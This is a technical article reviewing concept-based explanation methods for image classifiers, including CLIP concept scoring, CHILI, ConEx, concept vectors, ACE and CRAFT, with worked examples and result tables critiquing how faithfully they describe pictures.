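*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) reports a more favourable result. For photographs of the indigo bunting, a map of where CLIP's features matched "a blue-gray body" pointed to the right place 96.7% of the time, while "a red face" produced almost no response in the example shown. But the species does not have a red face, so the contrast resembles the one between orioles and auklets, which CLIP already handles well. The body is also easy to locate because it makes up most of the bird.

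### Context as evidence

CLIP's use of context is reasonable in itself. Water behind a bird is evidence that the bird is a gull, and a building's overall look is a reason to call it Gothic even if no pointed arch is in view. A classifier that ignored such evidence would often do worse.

But as with the crow's hidden tail, context can't show that a part is visible. Suppose that 80 out of 100 oriole photographs show the tail, and that a model scores "long tail" at 0.8 for all of them because it recognises the species. The score is right on average, but because it is the same for every photograph, it can't be used to tell which ones show the tail.

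Inferring hidden parts is riskier for buildings than for birds, because an oriole always has a tail but a Gothic building may have no trefoil arch. On MonumAI, too, the scores with and without the named element were almost the same. An explanation can therefore be wrong about the building as well as the picture.

An explanation could avoid this by showing separately how much of a concept's score comes from the part itself and how much from its surroundings.

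### CHILI: splitting the score

Kazmierczak and colleagues try to make this separation with a method they call CHILI ("Concept Hallucination Inhibition via Localized Interpretability"). It leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and works on versions of CLIP whose image network is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which gather information from the patches and add it to a summary. The final summary becomes the image embedding.

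Because the heads add their contributions together, the score can be written as a sum with one term for each patch i, layer l and head h:

S = Σ A(i, l, h) + ε

A(i, l, h) is how much head h in layer l contributes to the score for the phrase, using information from patch i. The remainder ε covers the starting value of the summary and the parts of each layer that aren't attention heads. For a single head, the values of A over all patches form a coarse map of the picture.

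CHILI first smooths each map by replacing every value with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. This removes isolated extreme values, which vision transformers are known to produce. These values seem to store information about the whole image, so their position on the map means little.

It then gives each head a weight, for which it needs training images with a known outline of some concept. CHILI marks the patches where the smoothed map is above its own average and compares the marked area with the outline. The overlap, IoU, is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The head's weight is the average, over these images, of

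1 − e^(−α × IoU)

where α is a constant. If α were 5, a head with an overlap of 0.3 on every image would get a weight of 0.78, and a head with an overlap of 0.05 would get 0.22.

Finally, CHILI multiplies each smoothed map by its head's weight w and adds up all the values to get the object score. It computes the context score the same way, using 1 − w instead of w. A bottleneck model can use the object score in place of the full CLIP score. Kazmierczak and colleagues show the user the five most important concepts, each with a heatmap of its object part.

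They measured the improvement by computing the AUC, again using pictures of the same class with and without the concept. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen picture with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Dataset | AUC, full score | AUC, object score | Class accuracy, full score | Class accuracy, object score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
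| CUB | 0.485 | 0.533 | 65.05% | 64.90% |
| MonumAI | 0.550 | 0.587 | 74.67% | 74.34% |
| ImageNet | 0.495 | 0.596 | 73.55% | 72.80% |

The object score is better on all three datasets but is still a poor detector. On CUB, it ranks about 53 out of 100 pairs correctly, practically the same as a rival method that also corrects individual attention heads (0.532). Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is incomplete and name the close-ups as one reason failures remain.

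CHILI gives each head the same weight for every picture, so it doesn't remove the patches outside the tail in a particular photograph. A head that usually responds to the named part keeps its high weight even when the part is missing and the head is responding to something else. The method also ignores the effects of early layers on later ones and assumes that each head has only one function. Setting the weights requires outlines, which reduces some of the savings in labelling that made CLIP attractive.

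Class accuracy falls by only 0.15 to 0.75 percentage points. Kazmierczak and colleagues take the tiny loss on CUB as a sign that classification there depends mostly on the object itself. But an object score that barely detects whether a part is visible may still contain most of the species information in the full score, which would also leave accuracy almost unchanged.

CHILI does somewhat better at outlining parts that are known to be in the picture. On ImageNet, the overlap between its maps and the true outlines rose from 46.2% to 47.7% for parts and from 57.1% to 60.2% for whole objects. An explanation also needs to recognize when a part, such as a tail, is absent, which is a different task.

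### ConceptSMILE: auditing concepts by masking regions

Two projects from 2026 use segmentation models, which outline things in a picture, to link concepts to regions. One audits existing concept scores and the other builds new explanations.

The audit in *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) used 40 photographs of the retina, ten from each of four public datasets. It examined three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The concept scores came from MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that answered a fixed question about the three concepts.

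Mollapour and colleagues divided each photograph into about seven regions and made 50 copies with different regions blacked out. They recorded how much each concept score changed, then fitted a simpler model to predict the change from which regions were blacked out, giving more weight to copies that remained similar to the original. On average, this model explained 85% of the variation in MedSAM's scores and 51% in the vision-language model's scores.

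The 85% means only that the reactions of MedSAM's concepts are predictable, and they could still depend on the wrong evidence. A lesion score that always depended on the same irrelevant corner of the image would be perfectly predictable too. For MedSAM's lesion concept, the simpler model explained between 84% and 89% of the variation on the four datasets. But when Mollapour and colleagues checked whether the regions it identified as important were the ones with lesions, the AUC was between 0.18 and 0.37, which is worse than chance.

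They also correlated the amount of relevant evidence they had masked with the size of the change in the score. The vision-language model did best on blood vessels, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.71 across the four datasets. But vessels run through most of the retina, so blacking out almost any region removes some of them, and a score that merely fell as the picture got darker could show a similar correlation. The optic disc is a stricter test because it covers only a small area, and its correlations were 0.17 to 0.38. Those for lesions were 0.18 to 0.45 and not statistically significant.

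In another test, Mollapour and colleagues added a date or a hospital logo to the photographs and measured how much of the explanation stayed the same, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc scored at least 0.96 with the date, but those for vessels scored only 0.25 to 0.43 with the logo. As with the probabilistic bird model, a score may be stable only because it hardly responds to anything.

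The audit is small, and Mollapour and colleagues note that black patches can look unlike anything in a real retina and that their results don't establish causes. The audit also doesn't compare how often each model detects lesions in retinas that have none, which would be the most direct test for hallucination.

### ConEx: keeping only concepts with a region

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) explains already trained classifiers and uses image regions to decide which concepts an explanation may contain. The language model GPT-4o proposes concepts for each class, and GroundedSAM, which combines Grounding DINO with a segmentation model, looks for each concept in that class's images. *ConEx* keeps a concept only if GroundedSAM finds it in at least 15% of those images and it passes a further test of how much of the object the outlined regions cover. This leaves 348 concepts for CUB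 and 3,602 for ImageNet.

For each remaining concept, they collected 100 outlined regions that show it and 100 that show other concepts, and passed them through the classifier. They then subtracted the average features of the second set from those of the first to get the concept vector. Using outlined regions keeps the background out of the vector. The average similarity between concept vectors and new examples of their concepts was 0.68, compared with 0.59 for vectors built from whole pictures.

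To explain a new photograph, ConEx uses the vector to map where the classifier's features resemble the concept, and multiplies this map by a second one that estimates how much each location contributed to the class. It also blacks out the concept's region and measures the relative drop in the class probability:

weight = (p − p′) / p

Here p is the probability for the full picture and p′ the probability after masking. If masking the beak lowers the probability of "hornbill" from 0.8 to 0.6, the beak's weight is 0.25. The final heatmap is the sum of the maps for all the class's concepts, each multiplied by its weight.

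Elisha and colleagues tested these heatmaps by removing the most important pixels first and tracking the class probability. On CUB, with a standard network, the average probability during removal was 8.2%, against 9.2% for the best competing method (lower is better). When they restored the most important pixels first, the figures were 59.5% and 58.1% (higher is better). The advantage is consistent but small. These tests measure faithfulness to the model and don't check whether the named concepts are visible in the image.

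A study with 58 participants tested the meaning of the concepts more directly. Participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates. They chose correctly 72% of the time with ConEx, and 58% and 34% with two older methods. People could recognise the concepts, but the method had located every highlighted concept in the picture, so the study didn't test what happens when a part is missing.

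That situation must be common, because on CUB, GroundedSAM found the average concept in only 39% of the pictures of its class, though GroundedSAM can make mistakes. When ConEx explains a new photograph, it draws its maps from the classifier's features and doesn't run GroundedSAM again to check that the concept is there. The map for a hidden tail should ideally be blank, but Elisha and colleagues report no test of this.

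A second check with GroundedSAM could remove any concept it cannot locate in the photograph. But as with the astronaut's "ski pants", removing a concept that the classifier wrongly detected would hide the error.

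## Concept labels borrowed from other images or other models

To avoid labelling concepts by hand, developers can score phrases with CLIP or borrow pictures already labelled for another purpose. A bird classifier's "beak" score, for instance, can come from a general photo collection in which annotators outlined beaks. The explanation then depends on a second set of pictures that its readers never see.

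### Learning a concept vector and applying it to new images

Kim and colleagues, who introduced concept vectors, record a trained network's features at one layer for pictures that show a concept and for random pictures. They then fit a linear classifier, which separates the two groups with a flat boundary. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary. Some of their concepts came from only 30 pictures found with a search engine.

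Two random groups of pictures would also give a vector, though a meaningless one. Kim and colleagues therefore train each concept's vector many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and reject the concept if its measured effect on the class is inconsistent across runs.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, used such vectors to turn a finished network into a bottleneck model. They trained each vector on 50 pairs of pictures with and without the concept. The score of a new picture x is

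score = (f(x) · v) / |v|²

where f(x) is the picture's list of features and v is the concept vector. If f(x) = (3, 1) and v = (2, 1), the score is (6 + 1) / 5 = 1.4. The network stays unchanged, and only the class layer on top of the scores needs training.

The formula leaves out where along this direction the linear classifier learned to place the boundary. A picture that scores 1.4 for "striped" ranks above one that scores 0.9, but we can't tell from the scores whether either picture shows stripes.

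On pictures of skin lesions, a model using eight borrowed concepts reached an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. On CIFAR-100, which contains small pictures in 100 everyday classes, using 170 borrowed concepts reduced accuracy from 70.1% to 52.0%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues raised it to 68.0% by adding a direct path from the features to the classes, but with that path the concepts no longer account for the whole decision.

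Borrowing concept labels also makes the concept scores less accurate. When Koh and colleagues used a linear predictor to read concepts from an ordinary network, the scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with the true values, compared with 0.84 for a bottleneck model.

A concept vector can also represent concepts other than the one it is named after. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues studied this in *Explaining Explainability* (2024) with Elements, a dataset of computer-generated pictures of coloured, textured shapes. In one version, triangles were the only shapes that could be red. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more alike, and Kim and colleagues' sensitivity measure then indicated that red contributed to the class "striped triangle". But the network had correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so it probably wasn't using the colour.

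The choice of counterexamples also affects how well a vector recognises its concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained vectors for medical concepts in pictures of skin lesions. With random pictures as counterexamples, the vectors recognised their concepts with only 50% to 65% accuracy, which is close to guessing. With pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the concept, accuracy was 60% to 75%. Vectors for irrelevant things, such as a ruler in the picture, reached 80% to 90%.

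Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, checked post-hoc bottleneck models against bird photographs. They ranked the concepts by their contribution to the predicted class and computed the share of top concepts that were labelled as present in the photograph. In many cases, even the most important concepts were absent.

However, this measure can count a correct explanation as wrong. A concept's contribution is its score times its weight, so a negative score and a negative weight give a positive contribution. If the lack of a hooked beak counts in favour of "goldfinch", "hooked beak" can rank near the top because the model detected that the bird doesn't have one.

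### One classifier explained with two sets of pictures

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues kept the classifier fixed and changed only the labelled pictures. The classifier sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The labelled pictures came from two collections, ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and Pascal (10,103), which both label objects and their parts.

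They began with a simple explanation method, which fits a linear rule that predicts the classifier's answer from the human labels and prefers rules with few concepts. The concepts with the largest weights depended heavily on the collection:

| Scene | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
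| bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Nothing about the classifier explains why "dog" matters for cornfields with one image collection and not with the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that such differences come from what the collections contain. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images.

A method that names individual neurons by the concept each responds to was just as unstable. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names depending on which of the two collections was used. One was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

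Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained a concept vector on each collection for the 32 concepts that were common enough in both. The vectors detected their concepts well within their own collection, with an average AUC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1.

That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because very different vectors can give the same scores. If two features always rise and fall together, a vector that uses only one is at right angles to a vector that uses only the other, yet both rank every picture identically. Comparing the two vectors' scores on the same pictures would better test whether they give different accounts of what a picture shows. The direction itself does matter for Kim and colleagues' sensitivity measure, which moves the features along the vector.

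Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend labelled pictures that resemble the classifier's training data. They acknowledge that few suitable collections exist.

They also examined how easily a network can learn the concepts. Explaining "bathroom" by "bathtub" makes little sense if the network recognises bathrooms better than bathtubs. They trained linear predictors for the concepts and compared them with the classifier's performance on its own classes. They used average precision, which is high when a predictor ranks the pictures that show a concept above the rest. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For the bird photographs, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and its five most important concepts all scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

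The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. To treat concepts and classes alike, Ramaswamy and colleagues adjusted precision as if every bird attribute were as rare as a single species, which appears in one photograph in 200. A predictor might flag 90% of the birds with black wings and 5% of the others. If a fifth of all birds have black wings, 82% of the birds it flags will have them. If only one bird in 200 has them, the same predictor will be correct for only 8% of the birds it flags. A low adjusted score for a common attribute therefore doesn't mean that the network can't detect it.

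### How many concepts people can check

A reader can check a concept-based explanation by looking at the photograph. To test how well this works, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave 125 people ten pictures each and asked them to mark which of the listed concepts were present. The participants also used an explanation based on those concepts to guess which of four scenes the classifier had chosen. One group saw example pictures instead of concepts.

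| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Classifier's answer guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| example pictures | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Participants missed more than a quarter of the concepts that were in the picture, even with only eight concepts, and the usual bird models have 112. A reader who can't find a listed concept may therefore have overlooked it.

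Ramaswamy and colleagues put the upper limit at 32 concepts per explanation. This limit comes mainly from participants' stated preferences: 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Participants were already worse at recognizing concepts with 16 than with 8.

### Why meaningless concepts can classify well

Comparing two explanations can reveal that they differ, but not which of them is right. The definition of faithfulness that Schmalwasser and colleagues use sets a standard that each concept predictor can meet or miss on its own. In symbols, a predictor π should minimise

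E[L(π(f(x)), c)]

where c stands for the true concepts of picture x, L measures the error of the predicted scores, and E is the average over the kind of picture the classifier is meant for. This article will call those the task pictures.

In *UFO*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) call an explanation "faithful" when it reproduces the classifier's output. Their results illustrate how this aim can conflict with describing the picture accurately. They explained an indoor-or-outdoor classifier with 16 concepts. The explanation's output differed from the classifier's by 4.20 on average when it used human yes-or-no labels for each picture, but by only 0.93 when it used continuous scores computed from the network's features. The human labels describe the picture more reliably, but the scores can carry extra information that the classifier used.

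Such additional information also explains why random concepts can classify well. Suppose a network's features depend on only two numbers, a and b, and its score for some class is 4a − b. Two random "concepts" are 2a + b and a − b. For a picture with a = 3 and b = 1, the concept scores are 7 and 2, and the class score is 11. A class layer can compute the same 11 by adding the first concept score to twice the second. It can do so for every picture, because

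(2a + b) + 2(a − b) = 4a − b

Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the general version. Let the matrix U describe the flat subspace that contains the features, let P hold the random numbers, and let s be the resulting concept scores. The class layer can then recover the features exactly as

U(PU)⁺s

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a matrix that here undoes the multiplication by PU. Besides a flat subspace and enough random concepts, the proof requires that the original class layer is linear and that any further function applied to the scores is reversible. Rounding the scores to yes or no would break the argument.

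Real features probably lie on a curved surface rather than in a flat subspace. Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a theorem showing that random concepts still preserve the distances between images in that case. The number of concepts needed grows in proportion to the surface's dimension but only with the logarithm of the number of features. The theorem doesn't fully explain their results, because exploiting it may take a nonlinear class layer and their experiments used a linear one. More direct support comes from a linear decoder they trained to reconstruct the features from the random concepts' scores. Its error fell steadily as they added concepts.

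In experiments on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of the unrestricted network. Models with meaningful concept names were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random concepts.

Changing the model's structure can limit this problem. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), attributes it to a "linearity problem" that lets recent models bypass the bottleneck. Two consecutive linear steps are equivalent to one, so the concepts between them need not restrict anything. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) replaces the single bottleneck with a hierarchy of smaller ones. With random concepts, this model reached 75% accuracy on a ten-class task, well below an ordinary bottleneck with the same number of concepts but still far above the 10% expected from guessing.

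### When the labelled pictures differ from the task pictures

A concept vector may work perfectly on the pictures that defined it and fail on the task pictures. "Striped" could mean the same thing in both and still look different to the network, for instance if the borrowed examples are fabrics and the task pictures are animals. Schmalwasser and colleagues use an existing theorem to limit the resulting error:

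J_task ≤ J_aux + ½d + Ω + λ

J_task is the average error of the concept scores on the task pictures, and J_aux is the average error on the borrowed pictures. The distance d measures how much the two sets differ in the network's features. Ω accounts for the limited number of pictures, and λ is the smallest combined error that a single predictor of the same type could achieve on both sets.

To estimate d, they train a classifier to tell from the features which set a picture belongs to. If it is wrong in a fraction ε of cases, then

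d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

A classifier that can only guess has ε = 0.5, which gives d = 0. For one that is wrong 10% of the time, d is 1.6 and the limit on the error is at least 0.8. This limit guarantees very little for scores between 0 and 1, because the error can't exceed 1 anyway.

The estimate is more useful as a warning, because it needs no concept labels for the task pictures. Across four sets of Elements pictures, it correlated with the actual increase in error at above 0.9.

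λ is negligible only if a single linear predictor can capture a concept in both sets. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat it as negligible because a concept means the same in both, but a network might represent striped fabrics and striped animals so differently that no single linear predictor can recognize stripes in both.

They repeated the test with the bird photographs and Broden, a general collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, and found a correlation above 0.85. Two datasets allow only four pairings, two of which pair a dataset with itself. In the mixed pairings, the positive examples came from one dataset and the counterexamples from the other, to imitate a developer who has no positive examples among the task pictures. A "beak" vector trained this way could succeed by telling the two datasets apart without detecting beaks. When both groups of examples come from the same source,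 a change of pictures may therefore do less damage than it did in this experiment.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Developers can avoid the shift by having another model, such as CLIP, label the task's own pictures, but this introduces the risk that the labels are wrong. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that both the number and the pattern of these errors matter.

Let δ be the label error for one picture: 1 if the labelling model marks an absent concept as present, −1 if it misses a present concept, and 0 if the label is right. For a linear predictor with a standard loss, training on the borrowed labels gives the same result as training on the true ones if δ × f_j averages zero for every feature f_j.

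Their example of a systematic error is a labelling model that reports "boat" wherever there is water. Suppose that out of 1,000 pictures, 200 show boats on water, 300 show open water and 500 show dry land. The labelling model then makes 300 errors, all on open water. For a feature f_j that is 1 when there is water and 0 otherwise, the average of δ × f_j is 300/1,000 = 0.30. A predictor can match these labels perfectly by detecting water, so a million more pictures labelled this way wouldn't correct it.

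Now suppose the labels are also wrong for 30% of the pictures, but at random. The labelling model misses 60 of the 200 boats and labels 90 of the 300 pictures of open water as containing boats. The errors in pictures with water largely cancel, so the average is (90 − 60)/1,000 = 0.03.

The average is still not zero, so random flips don't strictly meet the condition. They pull the scores towards the middle. About 70% of the pictures with boats carry the label "boat", as do 30% of the others, so the scores that best match the labels are about 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 1 and 0. A threshold of 0.5 still separates the two groups if the network's features distinguish boats from open water, so even frequent random errors do little harm.

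CLIP's errors are likely to be systematic, because its scores follow the class and the context more than the visible part.

### The test with known concepts

To measure these failures, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a set of pictures whose true concepts they knew. Their network had learned to identify shapes in pictures with several objects. Each task picture showed a single object with one of three colours, one of four shapes and one of three textures, which gives ten concepts and 36 classes.

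One study trained concept predictors with labels from different sources, then classified the pictures using either an ordinary class layer trained on the predicted scores or the correct rule for each class. For example, the rule classifies a picture as a red striped square if it is red, striped and square. It assumes that each score measures the concept it is named after, much as a reader of the explanation would.

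| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained class layer | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| task pictures, true labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| several objects, all with the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| out-of-distribution pictures, such as abstract patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| task pictures, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
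| task pictures, labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| task pictures, labels from DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| task pictures, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Wrongly named concept scores don't necessarily cause wrong predictions, because the class layer can adapt to them during training. If the "striped" score is consistently high for spotted shapes, the layer learns to use it as evidence for the spotted classes. The prediction is then correct, but the explanation gives "striped" as a reason for classifying a shape as spotted.

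With 25% random label errors, the correct rule still works for 98% of the pictures. The cosine similarity between the concept vectors in this case and the ideal ones was only 0.02, yet 98% of their concept judgements were right. This confirms that very different vectors can give mostly the same judgements about pictures.

Concept accuracy can be misleading too. Each picture shows exactly three of the ten concepts, so a predictor that marked every concept absent would have an accuracy of 0.70. The predictors trained on labels from CLIP and DINOv3, an image model that can also score phrases, fall below 0.70. The predictor trained on pictures in which all objects share the concept scores exactly 0.70, but the correct rule classifies 99% of its pictures correctly. Its scores are most likely in the right order but nearly all below the threshold for "present".

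Grounding DINO, the object detector, has the opposite problem. An accuracy of 0.85 means an average of 1.5 errors per picture, and a single error can make the class wrong. A predictor that recognised every shape but marked all colours and textures as absent would have an accuracy of 0.80. Applying the correct rule to its output would leave nine possible classes, and a guess among them would be right only 11% of the time.

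Missed concepts alone can't explain a result of 0.04, barely above the 0.03 expected from guessing. If the predictor missed an average of 1.5 concepts per picture and never reported a false one, randomly guessing the missing concepts would still give the right class for at least one picture in six. The scores must therefore have indicated wrong concepts or been on a scale that didn't suit a rule made for true labels of 0 and 1. If scale was the problem, 0.04 exaggerates how wrong the concepts were.

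Schmalwasser and colleagues also ranked the labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the network's features. Grounding DINO ranked first at 0.142, followed by CLIP at 0.152 and DINOv3 at 0.155. The correct rule reverses this order, putting DINOv3 first and Grounding DINO last.

The differences between the three correlations are tiny, and averaging over all concepts and features can hide a few concepts that fail completely. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the errors. Schmalwasser and colleagues say that errors must be both large and systematic to cause harm, and they measure size separately, but their ranking uses only the correlation. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because they used a different training method for Grounding DINO's labels than for the other two. The criterion can show that a labelling model's errors are systematic,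 but its results here give no reason to choose Grounding DINO.

The predictor trained on true labels for the task images made no concept errors, but leakage still occurred. The trained class layer used information in the predictor's scores beyond the concepts.

### From coloured shapes to photographs

Grounding DINO was trained on photographs, and Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute its poor results to the change to geometric shapes on a white background. Its result of 0.04 is therefore weak evidence of how well it would label a photograph of a bird.

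In other respects, Elements is easier than photographs. The network had learned to recognise the same colours, shapes and textures that serve as concepts, so a linear predictor can read every concept from its features. The skin-lesion vectors were only 60% to 75% accurate, which suggests that this is far from guaranteed elsewhere. Each Elements image also shows a single object on a plain background, so there is little context to mislead a labelling model. In photographs, boats appear with water and beaks with feathers, so systematic errors may well be more common.

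In Elements, a correct rule determines the class completely from the ten concepts, but most photographs have no such rule. The bird attributes, for example, don't determine the species, so a low score could mean that the concepts are wrong or merely incomplete.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested whether labelling errors are systematic on real photographs, using the first 50 bird attributes. The errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all had statistically significant correlations with the network's features, whereas randomly flipping 40% of the labels produced no such pattern. This supports the theory beyond images of coloured shapes, although with thousands of photographs even a weak correlation can be statistically significant. The test also counts every disagreement with the human labels as an error by the labelling model, but the human labels for these birds contain systematic errors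 too.

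## Concepts discovered inside the network and shown as image patches

Methods such as CRAFT look for patterns in the classifier's own features, so they need neither labelled concepts nor a second model to supply them. This avoids errors from outside labels, but the patterns have no names at first. Someone has to decide what the image patches for each pattern have in common, and the explanation of a new photograph then uses the name that person chose.

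### ACE: clusters of image segments

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced an early method of this kind, ACE, in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. It explains a whole class, such as "police van", rather than a single photograph. They applied it to 100 ImageNet classes and a standard network, in four steps:

1. Take 50 pictures of the class and divide each one three times, into about 15, 50 and 80 segments. The large segments tend to contain objects and the small ones textures.
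2. Resize every segment to the network's input size and record its features in a late layer.
3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with similar features, keep the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster, and discard clusters that are too small or come from too few pictures.
4. Treat each remaining cluster as a concept and rank the concepts by the share of the class's pictures for which Kim and colleagues' sensitivity measure is positive.

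ACE divides fifty pictures into about 7,250 segments and keeps at most 1,000 of them after the third step. The clusters look tidy partly because ACE discards most of the segments. When 30 participants had to find the odd one out among six images, they succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with hand-labelled concepts.

Some of the rankings were unexpected. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 training pictures of the class and found a jersey in 48 of them.

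They also pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still classified more than 80% of these pictures correctly, although random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would almost never be right. For those 20 classes, the network can classify with little information about how the parts fit together. A few patches of stripes may therefore faithfully explain why the network classified an image as "zebra", even though a reader will probably imagine a whole animal.

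### CRAFT: patches as mixtures of concepts

ACE puts each segment in a single cluster, but one patch can show both denim and tree bark. CRAFT, the method of Fel and colleagues, describes each patch as a mixture. It starts from pictures that the network assigned to a class, rightly or wrongly, and takes random crops from them. It then records each crop's features at a layer where no feature is negative, and looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to the table of features:

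A ≈ U Wᵀ

A has one row of features for each crop. W contains the concept vectors, and U contains the amount of each concept in each crop. No number in U or W may be negative, so the method can only build a crop by adding concepts. This is called non-negative matrix factorization.

In a hypothetical example, a network with only three features is given three crops from pictures of chain saws. The factorization produces two concept vectors, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1).

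| Crop | Features | Amount of concept 1 | Amount of concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mostly denim, some bark | (4, 3, 3) | 2 | 1 |
| mostly bark, some denim | (2, 6, 3) | 1 | 2 |
| equal parts of both | (2, 3, 2) | 1 | 1 |

The first row is correct because 2 × (2, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 3, 1) = (4, 3, 3). A person who looks at the crop with the most of concept 1 will see denim and may name the concept "jeans". They may name concept 2 "tree trunk" in the same way.

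To explain a new photograph x with features g(x), CRAFT keeps the concept vectors and searches for the amounts u that bring the mixture closest to those features:

minimise ½ |g(x) − u Wᵀ|², with no negative amounts

The closest mixture may still be a poor match. In the example, a photograph with features (0.5, 2, 5) gets an amount of 1 for each concept, the same as the third crop, although the photograph's features are very different from (2, 3, 2).

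This complicates the case of the astronaut whom the network classified as a "shovel". CRAFT took its concepts for that class from pictures that the network had called shovels, so it could describe the astronaut's trousers only with patterns from those pictures. A large amount of the "ski pants" concept could mean that the network's features for the two kinds of trousers are similar, or that the list had no better concept, in which case the error lies in the explanation method. The distance between the photograph's features and the closest mixture of concepts would help distinguish the two.

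CRAFT measures a concept's importance by multiplying all the amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1 and recording how the class score Y varies. The importance of concept i, called its total Sobol index, is the average variance that remains when every multiplier except M_i is fixed, as a share of the total variance:

S_i = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except M_i)] / Var(Y)

If the class score were 3M₁ + M₂, the first concept would cause nine times as much variance as the second, because variance grows with the square of the weight. The indices would be 0.9 and 0.1.

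Fel and colleagues also produce a heatmap for each concept, showing where it appears in the photograph. They tested whether CRAFT's explanations help people predict a classifier's answers. For a husky and wolf classifier with a hidden bias, participants who had studied the explanations predicted the classifier's answers correctly 94% of the time on average, compared with 82% for the best kind of ordinary heatmap and 62% without explanations. But in a task about understanding confusions between red foxes and kit foxes, participants with CRAFT's explanations scored 52%, worse than the 60% scored by those with no explanations.

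### How a pattern gets its name

In the last step of both methods, a person judges what each concept represents. Ghorbani and colleagues call the names in their examples a subjective interpretation, and Fel and colleagues write that the concepts for "chain saw" "seem to be" the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

People give the same patches different names. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 participants to describe each concept in one word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Ghorbani and colleagues consider this agreement a sign that the concepts have consistent meanings. But the choice of name matters when it is used to describe a new photograph, because a person seen from behind has no visible face.

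A pattern can also be too mixed to name. Late layers of a network tend to merge the features of everything in one class, so CRAFT lets users split an unclear concept. It takes the 10% of crops with the most of that concept and factorizes their features again at an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues tested the result by asking people to find the one crop among five that showed a different concept of the same class. Laypeople found it 61% of the time for the original concepts and 67% for the finer ones, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Machine-learning experts improved from 70% to 75%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

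Both methods show people extreme examples of a concept, either the segments nearest a cluster's centre or the crops that contain the most of it. A name that fits those patches may not fit a photograph with only a moderate amount of the concept.

### Rebuilding the network's output from the explanation

A coherent, easily named concept may still have little to do with the network's decision. To check this, Kumar and Ahuja use their simple sum, SURF, as a surrogate, which is a rule that turns the concepts back into class scores. For class i, it is

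ŷ_i = Σ_k α(i, k) × P(h)_k

where P(h)_k is the amount of the class's k-th concept in the photograph's features h, and α(i, k) is the importance that the explanation gives to that concept. They compare the result with the network's own scores for all classes, both directly and after converting the scores to probabilities:

EMD = ½ Σ |p − p̂|

The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the share of probability that the surrogate assigns to different classes than the network does. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the surrogate gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the EMD is 0.2.

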